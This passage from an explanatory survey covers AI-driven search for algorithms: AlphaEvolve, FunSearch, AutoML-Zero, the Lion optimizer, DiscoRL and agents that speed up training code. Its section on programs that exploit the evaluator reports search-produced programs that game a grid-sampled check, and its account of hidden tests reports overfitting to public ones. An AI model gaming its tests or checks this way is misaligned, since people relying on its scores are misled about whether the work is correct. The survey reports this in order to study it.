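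The case for learning in matrix multiplication has also weakened. AlphaTensor found the first method with 47 multiplications, so Kauers and Moosbauer knew that one existed, but they reached 47 from the standard algorithm without any learning. Moosbauer and Poole later set the record of 93 for 5×5 matrices by starting from a variant of the standard algorithm rather than AlphaTensor's.

In a flip graph, every step turns one correct algorithm into another, whereas stochastic search on assembly code makes random changes that usually break a sorting program. Kauers and Moosbauer had to find the flip rule, which works for tensors but can't be applied to sorting programs. AlphaDev found its sorting programs without such a rule or a correct program to start from, which is the strongest remaining evidence that learning helped.

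## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models that rewrite scored programs

To build AlphaDev, researchers had to design a game, a set of moves and a neural network for assembly code. A language model can already edit programs in ordinary languages, so its users need to supply little more than a starting program and an evaluator that scores each version. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023) and its more general successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), both work this way. Most of their tasks belong to setting C, where the specification is only a score.

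### The loop

Both systems are a kind of genetic programming, but a language model makes the changes instead of chance. It can read a program and its score, then propose a change that is likely to run and may have a reason behind it. In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
put the starting program in several separate populations
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose a population
    parent, others = draw programs from it, favouring high scores
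    prompt = task description + others and their scores + parent
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    score  = evaluator(child)
    if child ran and gave a valid result:
        store child and score in the population
    occasionally copy a good program to another population
return the best program found
```

The separate populations, often called islands, keep variants of one early success from filling every prompt. AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that groups programs by their features and keeps the best in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A long program can therefore survive even if a short one scores higher.

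AlphaEvolve's users mark the parts of the code that the model may change. The model usually outputs a passage to find and its replacement, so it doesn't have to rewrite the whole file. Some evaluations take hours, so users can arrange the tests in stages, and only programs that do well on the quick tests go on to the slower ones.

### One generation, traced on cap sets

FunSearch's best-known problem is finding the largest cap set in each dimension. A cap set is a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate, modulo 3. For example, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2) can't all belong to one, because they add up to (0, 3), which is (0, 0) modulo 3.

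In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points and 2⁶⁵⁶¹ collections of them. FunSearch therefore searches for a short function that builds a good collection. Fixed code goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. The language model rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities.

Here is an invented example in three dimensions, which have 27 points. The starting program gives every point the same priority:

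```
def priority(x, y, z):
    return 0
```

The fixed code then takes the points in numerical order and ends up with the eight whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The evaluator checks the collection and returns its size, 8. Suppose the population also contains a version with `return z`, which scores 8 as well. The prompt shows both programs with their scores, and the model replaces `return 0` with this line:

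```
    return 1 if z == (x*x + y*y) % 3 else 0
```

Nine points meet the condition, one for each pair of x and y, and no three of them add up to zero. The new score is 9, the largest possible in three dimensions. The system stores the program, and later prompts from this population will probably include it. The other populations do not include it for now. If the edit had contained a syntax error, the system would have discarded it.

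The winning function is also easier to learn from than a list of nine points. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) suggest that searching among programs acts as a prior favoring simplicity and structure, because many of the best mathematical objects can be described in short code, unlike most mediocre ones.

FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem and better methods for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. Novikov and colleagues compared the two systems and found that FunSearch needed far more samples from its language model than AlphaEvolve.

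| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One Python function | A whole file, in any language |
| Length of that code | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Can be hours, on many processors |
| Samples from language models | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of better language models | None | Better results |

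### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve found its matrix multiplication methods by improving a program that searches for them. The starting program was a standard gradient-descent routine that looks for a small number of rank-one tensors that add up to the matrix multiplication tensor. Two of Google's Gemini models, one fast and one more capable, rewrote this routine. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

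Gradient descent produces approximate values, so the evaluator rounded each one to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before checking the result. In one run, 15 successive edits to the routine added random noise and a penalty for values far from those multiples, among other changes.

| Matrices | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 times 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 times 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
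| 4×5 times 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 times 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. Its 4×4 method, which uses 48 multiplications, drew the most attention because nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 for real or complex numbers in 56 years. The new method uses complex numbers but also gives exact results for real matrices. Applied repeatedly to 1,024×1,024 complex matrices, it takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, 10% fewer than Strassen's method. Novikov and colleagues note that some older methods also use fewer than 49 multiplications, but these don't help with larger matrices because they can't be applied repeatedly to blocks.

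Anyone can check these methods by adding up the tensors, as with AlphaTensor, so they are among the most reliable results in the field, no matter how erratic the search that produced them was.

### The exponent for very large matrices

In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) worked on the theoretical exponent for multiplying enormous matrices. Theorists had already proved that any solution to a certain optimisation problem gives an upper bound on this exponent. The best bound, 2.371339, came from a version of the problem with about 25,000 adjustable numbers.

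The researchers reformulated the problem so that graphics processors could handle a larger version, with about 7 million adjustable numbers, and wrote a gradient-descent program to solve it. The program lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the program, running each candidate for about five hours on one processor, and brought the total reduction to about 0.000162, for a new bound of 2.371177.

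AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of the improvement, and the people who reformulated the problem contributed the rest. The team recomputed the bound with exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

The improvement is comparable to most from the past 40 years, but it has no practical use. For matrices with a million rows, it would save only 0.2% of the operations even if the hidden constants were equal. Dupont and colleagues expect a much larger reduction to require new mathematical ideas.

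### Gains inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors can't accept more jobs, so its memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was using and found this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

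| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more than 2 if they differ. The rule therefore avoids machine B, which would be left with 56 GB of memory and only two processors. Among balanced machines, it ranks the one with more room higher.

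The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on more recent workloads before using it throughout Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing capacity. The rule can't assign a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that another program has already approved.

AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel, a small program tuned for a particular chip, that multiplies matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. It changed the rule for dividing large matrices into blocks but left the multiplication itself alone, so the change couldn't make the answers wrong. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up roughly 5% of that time. According to Google, the work took days instead of months.

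AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32%. Because it changed the code that does the calculation, the team compared outputs on random inputs during the search and had experts confirm that the final version was correct for all inputs. In a smaller result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit design for a Google chip, a change that other design software had found independently.

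Only Google has reported the gains on its infrastructure, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements. The scheduling figure has the best support because measurements in working data centres agreed with the simulator.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it found a way for 593 non-overlapping spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

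Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao and one of AlphaEvolve's developers, extended this work to 67 problems and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions to most of the problems and improved on several, but on some it couldn't match published results.

Most of the experiments used a "search mode", in which each program is itself a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of quick trials. The programs tended to make broad changes early on and fine adjustments later. However, people can rarely understand why the final chain of programs worked, though they can still study the object it found.

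In "generalizer mode", a program has to work for every size of the problem. One example concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions with arithmetic modulo a prime p, there are p³ points, and mathematicians want the smallest such set. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms were already known, so the improvement is only in what follows them.

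The evaluator had tested the construction on many primes, which doesn't prove that it works for all of them. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived a proof and the formula for the size. A third, AlphaProof, then translated a proof of this kind into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

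A construction can also be useful without being the best. AlphaEvolve found a complicated construction for a related problem about Nikodym sets, which the mathematicians simplified by hand into a better one. Tao wrote a separate paper about the result.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but would have taken someone a long time to find. They consider it the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Because it searches for constructions, it can show that a set of a certain size exists but cannot prove that there is no smaller one.

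### Programs that exploit the evaluator

AlphaEvolve sometimes found high-scoring programs that didn't solve the problem. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and give the example of an evaluator that should check a condition everywhere but checks it only at certain points.

Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at every one of those points and negative everywhere between them. A random mistake would be unlikely to fit the grid so well, but a search that keeps whatever raises the score may find such a function if violating the condition allows a higher score. The evaluator could prevent this by proving that the condition holds throughout each interval between test points.

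Programs also exploited unreliable answers when an evaluator relied on a cheap language model. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had to add checks on output types and values after seeing programs exploit their evaluators.

An evaluator can be correct and still guide the search badly. In one of the 67 problems, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score that counts touching pairs doesn't improve when two cylinders move closer without touching, but a score based on the distances between cylinders does. Georgiev and colleagues found that the distance-based score made searches faster and more successful.

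Even a score earned without cheating may be partly luck. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested systems that design ways for a language model to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The designs that scored best during the search lost more than ten percentage points on new questions, while asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about five. A search that tries many designs on a small, noisy test will tend to select the lucky ones, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing the best candidates again on more questions.

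### What people supplied

According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users of its product based on the system provide code that already works correctly and measures of how well it performs. Choosing the right measure can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

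Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem, but their problems came from the mathematical literature, where the quantity to improve was usually already defined. Experts in other fields may have to work out what they want to improve as the results come in.

Advice in the prompt also affected the results. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. They didn't explain how to construct such a set, but AlphaEvolve soon found sets that left out roughly that many. On a new problem, nobody could give this hint with confidence. The researchers also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on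 the problem.

A cheaper, less capable language model was sometimes the better choice. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its output cost about a thirtieth as much per token. The cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

### Plain sampling at the same cost

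Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without some of its parts on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which concerns how many spheres can touch a central one of the same size. It did worse on both problems when every prompt contained the original program instead of improved ones, and when prompts lacked background information. On matrix multiplication, it also scored lower when it used only a small language model or could change only one function. However, these tests don't show whether the populations and other details of AlphaEvolve's design work better than a much simpler way of reusing good programs.

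Gideoni and colleagues compared an open evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods. Repeated sampling asks a model for many programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, builds the next prompts from a random selection of those that ran, regardless of their scores, and repeats. All three methods used models from the same Gemini family, equivalent prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. The comparison also includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, though its budget was probably much larger.

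| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| An uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
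| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a few of these results could change with another run. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that ShinkaEvolve, the more complicated system, produced better results for the resources it used.

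How people formulated the problem made a bigger difference. For the uncertainty inequality, all the methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Prompts also mattered, as ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with expert hints but in only one of three with minimal hints.

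The touching-spheres problem is the clearest exception to the pattern of similar results. AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while sequential sampling reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve, which also uses evolution, reached 402. Evolution alone therefore doesn't explain AlphaEvolve's advantage, which may have come from its budget or from how people set up the problem.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, it also beat the open systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine. This suggests that the details of an evolutionary system can matter, but comparing such systems can't show whether evolution is needed.

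### Keeping only the best program

Beck and colleagues tested "hill sampling", a method between repeated sampling and full evolution. It stores only the best program so far. In each round, a language model proposes 64 or 512 edits to that program, and the best edited version replaces it if it scores at least as high. The method does not keep separate populations or try to preserve variety.

They compared this with repeated sampling on three problems, using equal numbers of model outputs. Hill sampling did best on circle packing and minimum overlap, and there was no clear difference on sums and differences of sets. Training the model during the search raised the average score but not the best score, and only the best score counts for a discovery.

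On circle packing, hill sampling reached 2.635983085 in under five hours on eight GPUs, after 14 rounds of 512 edits. The previous published record was 2.635983077. The improvement starts at the ninth significant figure, so it is little evidence of how good the method is. The comparison with repeated sampling is more useful, though it rests on three runs per method and a different language model for each problem.

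These results fit AlphaEvolve's own test better than they first appear to, because Beck and colleagues also found that building on good programs helps, at least on some problems. They didn't need an elaborate way of storing those programs. Harder tasks might still benefit from one, since a method that keeps a single program can get stuck when every small change makes that program worse.

### What the edits change

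The final score doesn't show whether a run found a new algorithm or just better settings for an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined every edit in 121 runs of four open systems on six mathematical and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 iterations.

Changing numerical settings was the most common kind of edit. Edits that changed the program's overall design had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. Edits that brought in an outside library had 3.58 times the odds, but there were only 104 of them.

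About 30% of the lines that a typical run added were identical to lines it had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since two different ideas can share a line of code. But the share grew during 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that the systems used part of their budget returning to old versions.

The final program was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on contest problems. Most of the other edits contributed nothing to the final program, although some may have helped as examples in prompts.

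The contest problems had hidden tests as well as public ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems for which hidden-test scores were available. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score went up while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve's hidden rating rose by 1,606 points on the same problem.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured how much of the progress came from tuning. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. This improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases they compared the tuned program with the best score of the whole run, and it equalled or beat that score in 13. In one run, 100 iterations of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program produced a score of 0.886.

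The optimiser couldn't have invented those programs, because it never changed their structure. The language model had supplied the structure, often early in the run. For mathematical problems like these, it would probably be cheaper to use the language model to find a promising design and an ordinary optimiser to adjust its numbers.

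## Searching for better learning algorithms and training code

A system can also search for programs that train neural networks. Such a program might be an optimizer, which turns a network's gradient into a change in its weights, or the whole training script. To score a candidate, the evaluator has to train a network with it, which is slow. The machine in the earlier examples tested a million programs per second, so a 20-minute training run takes 1.2 billion times as long as one of those tests.

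The scores are also noisy, because a network's accuracy depends partly on its random starting weights. The search may therefore select candidates that scored well by chance, as in Gideoni and colleagues' tests. If 100 equally good candidates have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best score will be about 0.5 points above the average. Testing the winner again would usually expose the mistake, but each repeat requires another training run.

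Nobody can afford thousands of full-size training runs, so researchers search on small networks and hope that what they find also works on large ones. This raises the problem of generalisation again, because a learning rule can be better on every small network tested and no better on the large network people want to train.

### AutoML-Zero: evolution from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve complete learning algorithms from basic mathematics. Each candidate has three functions. Setup runs once, Predict computes an answer from an input, and Learn runs after each training example, once the right answer is available. For example, this program learns to predict a number as a weighted sum of the inputs:

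```
def Setup():
    rate = 0.01
def Predict(x):
    prediction = dot(weights, x)
def Learn(x, y):
    error = y - prediction
    step = rate * error
    change = step * x
    weights = weights + change
```

All weights start at zero. If the first input is (1, 2) and the right answer is 3, the error is 3 and the weights become (0.03, 0.06). The prediction for the same input then rises from 0 to 0.15.

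The search started with three empty functions and built programs from 65 operations at about high-school level. It used a form of genetic programming in which each new program replaced the oldest one in the pool.

Good programs are rare in this search space. On the weighted-sum task, only about one random program in 10 million did better than the standard method, even though the search was limited to the necessary operations and a fixed number of instructions. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

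In another experiment, the training examples came from small neural networks with random weights. When a program had to imitate only one network, evolution produced code with that network's weights written in, but with many networks to imitate, it produced a program that learns the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network with several layers. The search was easier because the researchers had again fixed the program's length and allowed only operations that two-layer networks use.

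They removed these limits for a test in which a program had to tell apart two kinds of object in images. During the search, they reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers so that one processor core could test thousands of programs per second. The best program from 20 searches then learned from full images of 3,072 numbers. The table shows its accuracy and that of two human-designed methods, which Real and colleagues tuned with as much computation as they had spent finding and tuning the evolved program.

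| Images | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| Reduced ImageNet photos | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Clothing | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The search used only small versions of CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, so the program it found carried over to larger inputs and new kinds of image. But the two-layer network it was compared with was a weak baseline even in 2020. The search language could not express convolutions, which the best image networks of the time relied on.

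Evolution also adapted programs to the test conditions. When training lasted only 10 passes through 800 examples, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, but with 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. This adaptation is useful if the real task is equally short, but a search based on short runs may favour methods that don't suit longer ones.

Some programs depended on their test tasks less obviously. A program might set its learning rate to the product of a vector with itself, just because it happened to have a good value on those tasks. The researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

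### Lion: a search that started from AdamW

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for a better optimizer, starting from AdamW, the standard one for large networks. The evolutionary search could change just the function that computes the weight update, using 45 mathematical functions. This starting point helped a great deal, since the best of more than 2 million random programs was still far worse than AdamW.

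Each test trained a small network on one TPU chip in under 20 minutes. A search used 100 chips for three days, enough for 21,600 tests of 20 minutes each. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about nine in ten did the same calculation as an earlier program, so the system could reuse the earlier score. The whole project took about 3,000 chip-days.

The researchers' target training jobs could be more than 10,000 times as large as these tests. To check whether discoveries would carry over, they tested the best programs on a task about 500 times as large as the original. At some point in a search, scores on the larger task began to fall while scores on the small task kept rising. This happened early in half of 50 searches.

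Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times as large, then tested those that beat the baseline on a task 100 times as large. The program they selected still contained an arcsine that made no difference to the results, a hyperbolic cosine whose value was never used, and the expression m/√(m²), which is the sign of m. They simplified the program by hand and called the result Lion.

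### The two update rules

Let g be the current gradient for a weight w, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Leaving out two minor corrections, AdamW does this at every step:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

Lion does this:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)
m ← 0.99m + 0.01g
w ← w − η(u + λw)

In both rules, m is a running average of past gradients. AdamW also keeps v, a running average of their squares, and divides m by √v. If the gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, m/√v is 0.01/0.01 = 1. If it alternates between 3 and −1, m is about 1 and v is about 5, so m/√v is about 0.45. AdamW therefore takes smaller steps when the gradients fluctuate. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves by exactly the learning rate η in both cases, so it usually needs a lower learning rate than AdamW.

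Lion stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. For one image model, AdamW needed at least 16 TPU chips and Lion needed 8. Training steps were also usually 2% to 15% faster with Lion.

People had already designed optimizers that use only the sign. Lion differs from a simple version of these by using two constants, 0.9 for the update and 0.99 for the running average. The search found this detail, and it mattered on at least one image task. When the researchers used the same constant for both, accuracy fell from 80.77% to 79.90% or less, below AdamW's 80.12%.

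### How much training Lion saves

The table shows the reductions in training that Chen and colleagues reported against AdamW or Adafactor, a similar optimizer that uses less memory.

| Task | Reported reduction |
|---|---|
| Training image classifiers on a large Google dataset | 3 to 5 times less computation, depending on the test |
| Generating images of 256×256 pixels | 2.3 times fewer steps |
| Predicting text from books, 731 million parameters | 2 times |
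| Predicting text from a very large dataset, up to 7.5 billion parameters | None |

The last row is closest to how companies train language models. There, models trained with Lion predicted text as well as those trained with Adafactor throughout training, and did slightly better on a set of language tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the dataset is huge and high-quality.

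Some of the image results also depended on the batch size, the number of examples the network sees before each update. The accuracies of 80.77% and 80.12% came from batches of 4,096 images, the best size for Lion, but AdamW did best with 256. Still, working well with large batches is a practical advantage, because many chips can share the work.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimizers for language models and tuned each one separately. Using the same settings for all of them would have been unfair, since Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. An optimizer has a speed-up of 1.4 if AdamW needs 1.4 times as much text to reach the same result.

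Lion had no clear advantage over AdamW in tests by Wen and colleagues. On models of up to 520 million parameters, it was at most 5% slower and sometimes a little faster, but it did worse relative to AdamW as models grew. They did not try it on their largest models, which had 1.2 billion parameters. They tested only language models, so their results do not apply to Lion's gains on images. Lion also still uses less memory than AdamW.

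Human-designed optimizers also turned out to give smaller speed-ups than reported. Several papers claimed that their optimizers trained models twice as fast as AdamW, but many had used a badly tuned AdamW for comparison. Changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

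The fastest optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, multiply the gradient by matrices instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speed-up fell from as much as 1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, they no longer improved scores on other language tasks. Wen and colleagues predict from 16 training runs that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, if the model were trained on a standard amount of data for its size. That is a long extrapolation, however, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, chose a variant of Muon.

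Lion's search could hardly have found these matrix methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their language lacked the functions needed for advanced optimizers such as Shampoo, an early member of the same family. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes AI agents that search a language with several matrix operations. The language also checks that each operation receives the right type of data, because agents that write unrestricted code often produce invalid programs. Like earlier domain-specific languages, it limits the possible programs to make the search more manageable, but it allows a wider range of algorithms than Lion's language did.

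### DiscoRL: a learning rule stored in a neural network

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards such as points in a game. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that its algorithms often come from other kinds of machine learning and don't suit it well. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a computer discover the learning rule instead. Their method, DiscoRL, produces a neural network rather than a few lines of code.

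This network reads a record of an agent's actions, predictions and subsequent rewards, then outputs targets for the agent's choices and predictions. The agent adjusts its own weights to get closer to those targets. While many agents learn this way in different games, gradient descent adjusts the network so that agents trained with it earn more reward. The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion had to rely on random changes instead.

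A human designer normally decides what an agent should predict, such as its total future reward. DiscoRL leaves the meaning of some predictions open. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions came to contain information about upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's later choices would be.

The researchers discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, agents trained with Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, better than agents trained with earlier rules designed by people. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale that usually sets random play at 0 and a human player at 1.

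The rule was discovered on those same Atari games, so its score on them doesn't test generalisation. But Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on Crafter and NetHack, two games of survival and exploration, none of which were used to discover it. A second version, Disco103, was discovered on a more varied set of environments and performed better still, which suggests that this variety helps a rule generalise.

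People can't read DiscoRL's rule, however. Chen and colleagues could see that Lion's program contained a useless cosine, remove it, and test whether both constants were necessary. Researchers can run DiscoRL's network and measure what it does, but they can't rewrite it as three lines of algebra or easily tell which part would fail in a new environment.

### Agents that rewrite training code

Language models can also edit the code that trains other models. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini was an early example. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-2 in the shortest time, is a natural test of this ability because each record comes with its code.

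*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the competition into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent receives the script that set one record and tries to match the next record. It may also get a hint, ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. Even with detailed hints, the best agents of mid-2025 struggled to reproduce the improvements. Because the hints supplied the ideas, the difficulty was mostly in turning them into fast, working code.

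Anthropic's models have since become much better at a related task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

| | Average speed-up | Time for a run that took one hour |
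|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3× | 20 minutes |
| Skilled person, after 4 to 8 hours | 4× | 15 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 52× | 69 seconds |

Anthropic made these measurements on its own models, and it warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is and does not represent a speed-up in real training. AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by 1% when it worked on code that Google's engineers had already tuned. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is less exact, because someone with several weeks might get far beyond 4×.

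The task also avoids the hardest part of the search for Lion, because the agent doesn't have to guess whether a new learning algorithm will work as well on a larger model. The checks show whether the faster code still works.

### Overnight experiments on small models

Autoresearch, a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, lets an agent change how a model learns as well as how fast the code runs. The agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts new text. It keeps the change if the result improves and otherwise restores the old script, a method called hill climbing. The agent can do 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night.

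adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes a session of 10.5 hours on one graphics processor that improved the prediction score by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size. With a fixed time limit, smaller batches allow more updates, so this change may help a five-minute run more than a long one. It also depends on the processor, since a faster one would fit more training into the same five minutes. Another improvement looks less tied to the time limit. The agent noticed that one group of weights had no regularisation, a standard restraint on large values, although skilled people had been tuning the code for months.

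Karpathy then let the agent run for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. He applied all 20 to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12, and this cut its training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

This is direct evidence that gains can carry over, but the gap was much smaller than the factor of 10,000 in Lion's case, and even the larger model trains in under two hours. Anthropic describes agents that found a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but the method did not transfer cleanly to the company's production-scale models.

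Karpathy suggests having many agents tune small models and moving the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. The search that produced Lion worked the same way, but with random mutations instead of language models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, also calls for careful tests of discovered methods across model sizes. Such tests need to measure how the gain changes with size, as well as whether the new method wins. Muon beat AdamW at every size Wen and colleagues tried, so it would have passed a test that checked only for a win, even though most of its advantage disappeared as the models grew.

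## AI agents given whole software and research projects

Karpathy's agent ran its own experiments overnight, but Karpathy had already chosen the question, the five-minute limit and the score. A whole research project also includes making those choices. The table divides a project into six steps, using the search that produced Lion as an example.

| Step | In the search for Lion | Automatic evaluator |
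|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Look for a better optimizer than AdamW | No |
| Decide what counts as success | How well a small network performs after a short training run | No |
| Build | Write an update rule | Yes, the code runs or fails |
| Test | Train networks with the rule | Yes, the score |
| Interpret | Work out which parts of the rule matter | Partly, since a machine can test an explanation once someone proposes it |
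| Judge the worth | Decide whether the gain justifies replacing AdamW | No |

The second step produces the evaluator used in the next two. Once someone has chosen a test, a machine can run it as often as the budget allows, but the results don't show whether it was the right test. Agents have completed large projects when people supplied a good test, but the evidence that they can do so without one is much weaker.

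### Bun: half a million lines translated in 11 days

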